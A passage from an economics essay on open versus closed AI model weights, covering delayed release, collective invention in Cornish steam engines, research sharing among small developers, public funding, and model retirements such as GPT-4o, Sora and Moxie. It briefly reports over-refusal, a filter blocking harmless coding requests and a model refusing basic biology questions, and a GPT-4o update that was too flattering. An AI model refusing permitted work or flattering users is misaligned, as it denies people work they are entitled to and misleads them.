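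Records of retired models suggest a higher figure. These models had earned 88% of their lifetime revenue on OpenRouter by the time their developers announced their withdrawal, typically 11 months after release. OpenRouter customers switch more easily than most, so a company with long business contracts would probably need to wait longer.

The right delay also depends on what people use the model for. A frontier version's share of programming work halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play halved in 29, but its share of translation didn't fall during its first year. A single twelve-month rule would cost a company that specialises in translation far more than one that sells coding tools.

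The free older model might also take customers from the newer one. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models move with their relative prices and capabilities. In the example, a model sold at $8 a unit brings in $4 billion over its life. Its revenue halves every four months, so publishing it after a year gives up at most $500 million. If the free model also takes 5% of its successor's $4 billion, the developer loses another $200 million. The total loss is then at most $700 million, or 17.5% of what one model earns, which only some developers could afford.

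If a firm waits a full year before releasing a model openly, the model's successor should usually lose few sales, because the best open models are only about two to seven months behind the frontier and better free alternatives would already be available. A delay of three months would be much riskier. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if open models closed about half of their early-2024 gap with the frontier, their market share would rise from 19% to 39%. Since customers can use a new model through the developer's service straight away, few would have reason to wait for the free version.

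Elon Musk's xAI has tried something close to this. In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 that August, a year after it launched Grok 2. The licence barred people from using the model to train other AI models, except for fine-tuning Grok itself. This restriction protected xAI from some of the copying that publication makes easier. Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but customers had no way to hold him to that date.

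## Must smaller developers share their models to compete?

Premise 4 also claims that small developers only fall further behind if they close their models too. A developer with little money can't test every idea itself. If ten small developers secretly try the same training method, they pay for the same experiment ten times. Publishing their results would let each one start from what the others found and spend its money on something new.

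Rival firms in older industries also shared technical knowledge, a practice Allen (1983) named in *Collective invention*. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of northern England told one another how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces ran. Anyone planning a new furnace could copy the best existing design and improve it slightly. Over the years the furnaces became taller and hotter and burned less fuel.

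### Steam engines in Cornwall

*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes a better-documented case, from the copper and tin mines of Cornwall. The mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and their coal was expensive because it came by sea from Wales. Engineers therefore rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot per bushel of coal.

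James Watt's patent, one of Boldrin and Levine's main examples, covered the most efficient steam engines from 1769 to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal compared with an older engine. They also obstructed rivals, including Jonathan Hornblower, who had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781.

Progress remained stalled for about eleven years after the patent expired, while the mine owners enjoyed their savings and neglected their engines. Then, in 1811, a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly listing of each engine's design, operation and fuel efficiency. The next year Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine that he chose not to patent, and it became the standard Cornish design. Bessen and Nuvolari report in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* that Cornwall's share of British steam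 patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% over the next four decades.

An article critical of patents, FEE's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), gives these figures for the best engines:

| Year | Best duty (millions) | Type of engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 10 | Newcomen engine, the type before Watt's |
| 1777 | 18 | Watt's first engines |
| 1792 | 26 | Watt's engines at their best |
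| 1814 | 55 | High-pressure engines |
| 1852 | 110 | Later Cornish engines |

FEE calculates that duty grew by 3.8% a year up to 1813 and 8.5% a year afterwards. These are simple rates; compounded, they are 2.3% and 3.9%. The second rate also includes the jump from 26 to 55 million. Counting from 55 million, the best engines improved by only 1.8% a year after 1814, which is slower than before. The claim that sharing sped up the best engines therefore depends on crediting the *Reporter* with high-pressure steam. That seems too generous, because Trevithick had patented a steam engine in 1802, well before the *Reporter* existed.

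Average engines are a fairer test, since publishing results mainly helps people who are behind. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the Cornish engine in 1844, reported that average duty had risen from 28 million in 1821 to more than 50 million. Some of the earlier gains only made up for neglect. Seventeen of Watt's engines had averaged 19.6 million in 1793, according to *The Cornish Pumping Engine*, but three engines at the Dolcoath mine reached only 13, 8 and 8 million in 1811. By 1827 those three had reached 30 to 45 million. Dolcoath's coal bill fell by 59% between 1811 and 1823, even though the mine was running more engines.

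Historians disagree about how much of this was due to openness. Selgin and Turner argue in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011) that high-pressure steam came late for other reasons, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous, and that Watt's patent may even have hastened it. Sean Bottomley writes in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their invention. If they are right, the years under patent are weak evidence of how secrecy and exclusive rights affect progress.

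Nuvolari's thesis, *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, adds that duty stagnated after mining declined, having risen fastest while mining was expanding and each new engine was a chance to try a new design. Nuvolari also doubts that the engineer Arthur Woolf had much influence over the *Reporter*'s figures, though the historian Bridget Howard has suggested that Woolf set it up to advertise his own engines. In a trial of Woolf's design against a simpler one, the *Reporter*'s compilers recorded a draw, and the mines then chose the simpler engine because it was cheaper to build.

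The *Reporter* probably helped. Engineers had no theory that could predict how a change would affect an engine, so they learned a lot from seeing how hundreds of other engines performed. But nobody can separate its effect from those of the mining boom and high-pressure steam.

### Why the mines shared

Sharing suited the people who owned and built Cornish engines. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked for one mine after another and used their published results to win the next job. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari mentions several unsuccessful proposals for similar reports in the textile districts.

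Bessen and Nuvolari argue that firms can also share improvements without losing profit while an older technology still sets the price. Suppose handloom weavers make a length of cloth for $10 and the new power looms make it for $6. As long as there are too few power looms to supply everyone, the price stays near $10. If one mill cuts its cost to $5 and tells its neighbour how, both earn about $5 a length, and the first mill loses nothing by sharing. Once power looms can supply the whole market, competition pushes the price down towards their cost, and a mill does better by keeping its improvements secret.

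American industry followed this pattern. Power looms in 1835 needed 79% less labour than handlooms to weave a yard of coarse cloth, mostly because of inventions that nobody patented or whose patents nobody enforced. Extensive sharing ended in the 1830s, around the time power looms finished replacing handlooms. Steel mills shared their methods from 1867 until 1877, when steel rails had captured more than half the rail market, and then refused to license their remaining patents to newcomers.

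Several of these conditions hold in AI. No theory reliably predicts which training method will work, and researchers build careers on published results. Competitors also share some ownership, since Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax while competing with all three. Expensive closed models and a shortage of chips also help keep prices up. But these conditions give much more protection to a developer that publishes a method than to one that publishes weights. A rival needs time and skilled staff to use a method, whereas a hosting company can start selling access to published weights within days.

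### Ten small developers and one large one

Suppose ten small developers can each fund one unit of research, and a large closed developer can fund thirty. If the ten share everything and never duplicate one another's work, each can use ten units. The large developer can also read what they publish, which gives it up to forty.

| Arrangement | Each small developer can use | The leader can use | Leader's advantage |
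|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works in secret | 1 | 30 | 30 to 1 |
| The ten share, and the leader learns nothing new | 10 | 30 | 3 to 1 |
| The ten share, and the leader uses everything | 10 | 40 | 4 to 1 |
| The ten share, but only half of each one's work helps anyone else | 5.5 | 35 | 6.4 to 1 |

Sharing is much better for the small developers than working alone, but it doesn't close the gap. If the leader uses everything they share, its lead grows slightly, from 29 units to 30. But the ratio, which probably matters more, falls from 30:1 to 4:1. If each tenfold increase in units again adds the same number of points, that removes about 60% of the gap in scores. More developers would narrow it further. A hundred of them would have 100 units against the leader's 130, but they could never overtake a leader that uses everything they publish.

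The leader may gain much less than that, because it may already have tried most of the same ideas. When DeepSeek published R1, Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had an interest in saying so, but we would expect a company that had started earlier and run far more experiments to have found those ideas first.

Sharing can also put small developers ahead in areas the leader neglects. If the leader devotes only two of its thirty units to an area such as recognising speech in minority languages, ten developers who pool ten units of work on it lead by five to one. The leader could read their work and reach twelve units, but it would still have to care enough to build the product.

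Small developers could also share only with one another. Von Hippel (1988) found in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers at competing firms informally trade know-how. The American steel mills required licensees to open their plants to the other members. Such a club would keep the leader at thirty units, but it would give up the publicity and outside help that come with a public release, and any employee who left for the leader would take the club's secrets along.

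### What AI developers actually share

The Chinese laboratories most resemble the Cornish mines. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering, and Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 the following year. Z.ai's GLM-5 adopted a later DeepSeek method for processing long texts with less computing. Muon, a training method, came from the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators. Moonshot showed in 2025 that it worked on large models and needed about half as much computing as the usual method, and Z.ai then used it for GLM-4.5.

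These exchanges saved a lot of duplicated work, but they don't show that sharing is what keeps the Chinese laboratories close to the frontier. Distillation and cheaper staff help too, and Alibaba is not a small developer. On his podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert relayed a Moonshot engineer's view that catching up costs less than pushing the frontier forward. Muon also shows that a leader can benefit from open research by hiring the people who do it, as OpenAI did with Jordan.

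Fully open projects publish their data and code as well as their model weights, but they have fewer users. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, does this with its OLMo models, as does Stanford's Marin project. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 people downloaded one of Meta's small Llama models about 6 million times a month and a similar OLMo model 29,000 times. Download counts understate these projects' contribution because other developers can reuse their data and code. Marin, for example, trained its first model partly on text that Ai2 and Nvidia had prepared and published.

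Many more people fine-tune existing models. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, reported in *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* in August 2025 that more than 40% of the new language models appearing on Hugging Face each month were adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen. These adaptations spread the benefit of Alibaba's work widely, but little of the improvement makes it back into Qwen. The maintainers of Linux can merge corrections from thousands of programmers into one program, but combining thousands of fine-tuned models is much harder because each has changed the same weights differently. Tan and colleagues add that records of how people use open models would help to train better ones, but these records stay scattered among the many companies that run the models.

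The size of the best models also limits who can take part. Florian Brand, Lambert's guest, expected fine-tuning Kimi K3 to take a lot of engineering.

Developers can pool computing power as well as ideas. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on chips in five countries. The sites trained separately and combined their results only periodically, so ordinary internet connections were enough. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active weight per token. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3, published a month later, used 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 55 times as much computation. A year later, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster, starting from weights that Z.ai had published. Spreading training across many sites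 lets small developers combine their computing power, but in the example their total is still only ten units.

### Free riding and tighter terms

Each of the ten developers would do best by reading the others' work and keeping its own secret. It would then have ten units while the other nine had nine each. If all ten kept their work secret, each would be back to one unit. Economists call it free riding when someone uses what others share without contributing. Tan and colleagues worry most about free riding by the largest companies, which can use volunteers' data sets, tests and fine-tuning techniques to improve closed models.

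Developers can keep sharing models despite free riders if they gain enough from publishing, as Chinese start-ups often have. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open releases bring these companies the attention they need to attract investment and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, so they lose less by letting others run the current ones. Both reasons could weaken as the companies become better known and acquire more chips.

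Alderson thinks this is already happening and describes a general trend towards tighter licences, but his examples vary more than that suggests. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. But Moonshot set almost the same terms for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and they don't affect small developers. The French company Mistral has gone back and forth. It published its first model in 2023 with hardly any restrictions, required a paid licence for commercial use of Mistral Large 2 in 2024, and lifted that requirement for Mistral Large 3 in 2025.

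Alibaba's decisions matter more because many developers build on Qwen. When Alibaba offers a new model only through its own service, they have to keep using an old one or build on another company's model. Alibaba changed course in July 2026 and announced that its next large model would have open weights. MiniMax, meanwhile, had been making its licences steadily more restrictive, according to Brand.

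The Chinese government could also end the sharing. Webster notes that it could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Small developers elsewhere have no say in that decision. Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" that July, but he asked for security and control in the same speech, and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

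### Keeping a specialised model closed

A small developer can also take a published model, adapt it for one purpose and keep the result private. Suppose a company spends $2 million collecting X-rays of animals and fine-tuning an open model to read them. A thousand veterinary clinics each pay $300 a month for the service, which costs $50 per clinic to run. The company recovers its investment in eight months. If it published the weights on the first day, another host could offer the same service for $60, and the company would probably never recover the cost of the X-rays.

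This company can close its model without falling behind, because it can fine-tune the next open model when one appears. It free rides on whoever paid for the base model, but it has also paid to create something new. Under Premise 2, it may therefore keep the model closed for a time. It could still publish its general methods, which would help developers in other fields without giving competitors the X-rays.

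The image generator Midjourney shows that a small developer can keep its model closed and compete with very large firms. The company took no venture capital and said in August 2022 that it was already profitable. Stability AI published the weights of its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, the same month. Outside programmers built many tools around Stable Diffusion, but in one quarter in early 2024 Stability took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, according to The Information. This comparison doesn't prove that closure is the better strategy, because the two companies differed in many ways besides openness, including how well their managers controlled spending. Several of Stable Diffusion's creators later founded Black Forest Labs, which publishes some of its models and sells access to the best.

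Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Small developers that want to build general models need one another's work, because none of them can afford enough research alone. A company with a specialised product needs somebody to publish a good base model, but it doesn't have to publish its own.

### Public money

If every small developer reasons like the veterinary company, somebody else has to pay for the base models. Governments are an obvious candidate, since they already pay for other things that benefit people who haven't contributed. They can also require a developer they fund to publish everything, because it doesn't need sales to recover its costs.

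The ATOM Project calls for the United States to support several laboratories, each with at least 10,000 advanced chips, and warns that splitting the money among many small projects would not produce leading models. At $2 an hour for each chip, 10,000 chips cost about $175 million a year. Anthropic spent more than that on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026. A government could therefore afford the plan, but it would not match the largest companies' spending. Funding so far has been smaller. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2 for open models to support scientific research.

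Switzerland's Apertus shows the promise and limits of public funding. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on text in more than a thousand languages and published it with its data and code in September 2025. By the same estimate as before, the larger version took about twice as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet it did considerably worse on standard tests. Its developers deliberately accepted some disadvantages, such as leaving out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. Even so, public funding evidently doesn't give a developer the know-how of an experienced laboratory.

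Tan and colleagues acknowledge that public projects can be slow, wasteful and open to capture by special interests, but argue that well-run institutions have produced GPS and the internet, and that governments could fund existing non-profits instead of building models themselves. They also want public money to pay for running models, because published weights are of little use to a school or charity that can't afford the chips. This would help many people who have gained little from openness so far, but the cost would rise with every new user, unlike the cost of training.

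In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He accepts that it would never match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes limited resources would push it towards ideas they overlook. In the example, a public grant of twenty units would raise the shared research from ten units to thirty. A leader that used all the shared research would have sixty units, so its advantage would fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The grant would also help the leader, but a government has less reason than a rival company to mind, because the leader's customers would benefit too.

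## What happens to niche users when a company drops a model or product?

The veterinary company's thousand clinics can use its X-ray reader only while the company runs it. The counterargument about niches is that large firms lead overall but abandon products that serve too few people. How much this matters depends on why companies drop products that people value and whether anyone else can take them over.

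### Why a company drops a product people value

Suppose a hosted model costs $2 million a year to run, brings in $1.5 million, and is worth $10 million a year to its users. The company loses $500,000 a year, so it has a good reason to close the service. But closing it saves $2 million in costs and eliminates $10 million in benefits, a net loss of $8 million a year for the company and its users combined.

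Raising the price fails if users value the service very differently. Suppose 150,000 people would pay at least $10 a year, 15,000 at least $100, 1,500 at least $1,000, and so on in proportion up to $2,900. Any single price in that range brings in $1.5 million. At $10 everyone uses the service, and its total value to them is $1.5 million × (1 + ln 290), or about $10 million. The company could charge richer users more, but it would need to know who they were. The users could make up the missing $500,000 themselves, but each would rather the others paid.

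The loss is smaller if users have a good substitute. If they can switch to another model that is worth $9 million a year to them after its running costs, closing the old one costs them $1 million and saves $2 million, so the company is right to close it. In this example, closure does harm overall only if the substitute is worth less than $8 million.

When chips are scarce, a company may close even a profitable service. Suppose revenue rises to $3 million, for a profit of $1 million a year. If the company could use the same chips to serve programmers at a profit of $2 million, it would make more money by closing the service.

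A smaller company might gladly take over what a large one drops, but it would need the model's weights. If it could run the original service for $1.2 million, the $1.5 million in revenue would leave $300,000, which is negligible for a company the size of OpenAI but could support a small business.

### GPT-4o, Sora and Moxie

| Product | Announcement | End of access | What users could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
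| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | Newer models, or GPT-4o through the programming interface |
| GPT-4o through the programming interface | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | Newer models |
| Sora app | March 24, 2026 | April 26, 2026 | Exported videos, and Sora through the programming interface |
| Sora through the programming interface | March 24, 2026 | September 24, 2026 | Exported videos |
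| Moxie robot | December 2024 | By January 30, 2025 | A replacement that owners could run at home |

OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), Sam Altman then assured users of ample notice before any retirement. OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice when it retired the model in February 2026. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

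OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and used it for creative work. It said it had improved newer models in these respects, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If OpenAI counted free users, who could no longer choose the model, the figure understates its popularity among those who could.

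Some of what users were attached to may have been bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and bereaved families have since sued the company over the suicides of people who had confided in ChatGPT.

Developers who built products on GPT-4o had longer to prepare, but less time than they might have expected. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It is giving six months for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4o, and its list of retirements includes no reason for the difference. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working on the same day as the original. Their owners can't simply fine-tune a newer OpenAI model, because the company is closing its self-service fine-tuning and won't let even existing customers start new jobs after January 6, 2027. This especially affects niche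 users, many of whom depend on fine-tuning.

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was more than a niche product. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that its daily users peaked at around a million and then fell by more than half, while it lost roughly $1 million a day. After that fall, the loss was more than $2 a day for each daily user, or over $60 a month, when a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that Altman told employees closing Sora would free resources for the next generation of models. OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and business customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown*.

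Many of Sora's users probably wouldn't have paid what it cost to serve them, so closing the app was reasonable. Small studios that had built their work around the model had more to lose. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* warns that the company will permanently delete users' data, so studios had to save any old videos they wanted to keep. After September, they couldn't make new ones with the same model.

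Moxie was a $799 robot companion for children, made by a small company called Embodied. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* explained that an investor had withdrawn at the last minute, that the robots would probably stop working within days, and that the company couldn't offer refunds. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) points out that parents had to explain to their children that a beloved companion was, in effect, dying.

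Embodied also told owners that nobody could run Moxie without its servers, but its own staff disproved this within weeks. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered software that let owners run the robot from a home computer if they installed a final update before the servers shut down. The company offered no technical support, security fixes or guarantees, and directed questions to Reddit. Parents who weren't good with computers had to find somebody to help them save the robot.

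The Moxie case suggests that niche users take an even greater risk with a small closed developer than with a large one, because a large company that drops one product can still give notice and export data. The case doesn't support the claim that large firms neglect small groups.

### Meta's protein models

Meta, by contrast, dropped a project after publishing the weights. ESMFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, 60 times faster than Google DeepMind's AlphaFold but less accurately. In November 2022 Meta AI published the models and a database of more than 600 million predicted structures. The following year Meta laid off the team of about a dozen scientists. According to The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*, which summarises a Financial Times report, Meta saw no business potential in the work.

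Biologists could keep using ESMFold, and other organisations could distribute it, as the software company Wolfram does with its *ESMFold-V1 Trained on UR50 Data*. But Meta stopped maintaining the code, which it last changed in February 2024 and archived with 115 reported issues still open, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects.

Alexander Rives, who had led the team, told Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, that "Meta is not a biotechnology company". To fund further work, he founded a start-up, EvolutionaryScale, with a core group of his colleagues and raised more than $142 million. Biohub, a non-profit started by Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, now pays for the research that Meta dropped. It has since recruited the start-up's team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*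 (2026).

In May 2026 Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2 and an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 15% and 88% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target and the type of protein. Scientific American (2026) reports that the model is fully open, with no restrictions on commercial use.

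The scientists could probably have built these successors even if Meta had kept the original weights private, because they knew how to make them and found funding. Publishing the weights mainly helped everyone else, who could keep working with them during the nearly three years between the end of Meta's project and Biohub's release.

### Fable 5 and the government

Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 even though Anthropic wanted to keep selling it. The company released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, it received a US government order to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

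The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers regained access to a slightly changed service the next day. Anthropic admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter would block more harmless requests during routine coding and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users also complained that the model now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

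The suspension probably did little lasting damage, because few customers could have come to depend on a model in three days. But a similar order against an older model could stop a hospital's software in an afternoon, even if the developer had promised to give notice before withdrawing it. People who had downloaded a model could keep using it despite such an order. That would help them if the order were a mistake, but criminals could also keep using a model that had been suspended for good reason.

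### What open weights preserve

OpenAI will shut down whisper-1, its paid hosted version of the speech recogniser Whisper, on February 26, 2027. Customers can keep using the model by downloading it, because OpenAI published the weights in 2022. According to Real Python, the largest version has 1.55 billion weights and Whisper can run on an ordinary processor. Those weights take up only about 3 gigabytes.

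OpenAI is also retiring its text-to-speech models tts-1 and tts-1-hd. It has never published their weights, so customers who have built a product around one of the models' voices can't keep that voice. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asked the company to reconsider because "familiar voices matter". Another feared that retiring an image generator would ruin a game's visual identity.

Open weights preserve a fixed copy that anyone can host or adapt within its licence. The copy won't recognise the names of new drugs unless somebody trains it further, and nobody is obliged to fix security flaws in the software that runs it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Whisper* notes that OpenAI has not fully documented Whisper's training data, so users may also be unable to rebuild the model.

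Some users also cannot afford to run the copy. At $2 an hour per chip, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 cost about $1.1 million a year. A thousand clinics could share them for about $1,100 a year each, but one clinic could not pay for them alone. Niche users are better protected when their model is small, as many specialised models are.

We can think of published weights as insurance for a model's users. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company will close a service in the coming year, that its users would then lose $8 million, and that there is a 50% chance that somebody could run a public copy in its place. Publishing the weights then has an expected value to the users of 0.2 × 0.5 × $8 million, or $800,000. If the model is so large that the chance of somebody running a copy is only 5%, the expected value falls to $80,000.

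### Small languages

A company earns little from supporting a language with few speakers, and those speakers often have no good substitute if the company drops it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded 310 hours of Māori speech for the project in ten days, and that the first model was 86% accurate.

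Te Hiku used DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla. Mozilla laid off much of its speech team in 2020 and later discontinued the project. Some former staff founded Coqui to continue the work, but the company closed around the start of 2024. By then Te Hiku was using free tools from Nvidia, which reported that Te Hiku's Māori recogniser had reached 92% accuracy.

Two successive sponsors had abandoned the software, but the project survived because Te Hiku controlled the recordings and could use them to train a model with different tools. For a small language, the data may be harder to replace than the weights. Te Hiku has not made its recordings freely available, because it wants Māori people to decide who benefits from them. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for open tools than for publishing everything.

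Large companies sometimes serve small languages too. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, an open speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. Meta is unlikely to have expected much revenue from most of those languages. As with ESMFold, Meta could stop the work at any time, but people could keep using the published version.

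### How long a niche stays open

General models often overtake specialised ones. In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model trained on a large collection of financial documents. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, which had no special financial training, correctly answered more than two-thirds of a set of questions about company reports, compared with 43% for Bloomberg's model. OpenAI now recommends replacing gpt-5.3-codex, which it had specialised for programming, with the general model gpt-6-sol. A small developer that serves a niche because general models do badly there may not have long to recover its costs.

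Large firms neglect groups of users that bring in little revenue, but they don't neglect every small group. In protein research, the advances of 2026 came from further specialised models, including a proprietary one from Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug discovery spin-off. Drug companies are a small group, but they have plenty of money.

In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the group whose work had won two of its members a share of a Nobel Prize. Giving AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction within Google because it brought in little direct revenue. But the public database and prediction server are still running, academics can obtain the weights of AlphaFold 3, and independent groups have built their own versions. John Moult, who co-founded the field's main competition,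 expects little harm "because other people are now doing it, too."

Some users need the old model even when a better one exists. A researcher repeating an experiment needs the model the original study used. A replacement can also be worse in the one respect that matters to a particular customer. In *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated*, developers complained that the newer version of a speech model cut off the ends of recordings and that OpenAI was withdrawing the older version, which they preferred.

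Niche users face frequent disruption. OpenAI lists more than thirty models or groups of model versions for shutdown between December 1, 2026 and April 1, 2027. It recommends a replacement for each, and most customers are probably better off with the newer model. But it will shut down one of them, gpt-image-2, less than ten months after the date of its only listed version.

Open projects can be abandoned too. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2019 and found that 16% had at some point lost the few developers they most depended on. New developers kept 41% of those projects going. Fewer developers would probably step in to rescue less popular projects. Niche users of an open project can therefore keep using their copy while they wait for a new maintainer, but they may have to pay for the maintenance themselves.

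### Remedies

The simplest remedy is longer notice. In the example of the service losing $500,000 a year, six more months would cost the company $250,000 and give users about $5 million of benefits. Most users could test replacements in that time. But notice only postpones the loss for people who have no good substitute, and a company that has run out of money can't afford to give any.

A company can also preserve the weights without publishing them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research on older models and, more speculatively, the models' welfare. Storage is cheap, and keeping the weights means that Anthropic could bring a model back, but the promise doesn't entitle anyone to use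 the model in the meantime.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models because, it says, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* doubted that a rarely used model would cost much to keep available. At $2 an hour for each chip, keeping one copy running on eight chips would cost about $140,000 a year, a trivial sum for a company of Anthropic's size. Engineers would also have to maintain the software and safeguards, and a popular model would need many copies. Still, Anthropic could probably afford to keep several old models available to people willing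 to wait for an answer or pay extra.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi points out another weakness of the company's promise, which is that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests arranging for somebody else to look after the weights until it is safe to release them.

Business software has a similar arrangement, called escrow. A supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who gives it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An AI developer could deposit its weights along with the code and instructions for running them. Escrow would have served Moxie's owners much better than relying on Embodied's staff to write a replacement while the company was collapsing. It works less well for a very large model, because customers would also need somebody to run it. Depositing a dangerous model is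 risky because it gives thieves another place to steal it from.

The most generous remedy is to publish the model's weights when the service ends, provided the model passes the safety tests for any other release. The company gives up less this way than under a policy of delayed release, where it publishes a model while still selling it. But a retired model may still have commercial value. OpenAI told CBS News that the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world for robotics (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*), so Sora's weights might help OpenAI's rivals in that field.

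In *Release Sora 2 open weights before shutdown*, a user asked OpenAI to publish the model or a carefully chosen part of it. OpenAI would have had to consider how much a public copy would add to the supply of convincing fake videos. For GPT-4o, the risk that people would use it for hacking is a poor reason to withhold the weights, since today's open models are far more capable. The risk to vulnerable users is a better reason, and it favours paid access to a monitored version, like Anthropic offers for Opus 3.

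The veterinary company could safely promise to release its model, because an X-ray reader for animals poses little danger. It could deposit the weights when it signs up its first clinics, with instructions to publish them if it closes the service. This would cost very little while the company stayed in business, and clinics might be more willing to buy from a small company if they knew they could keep the model.
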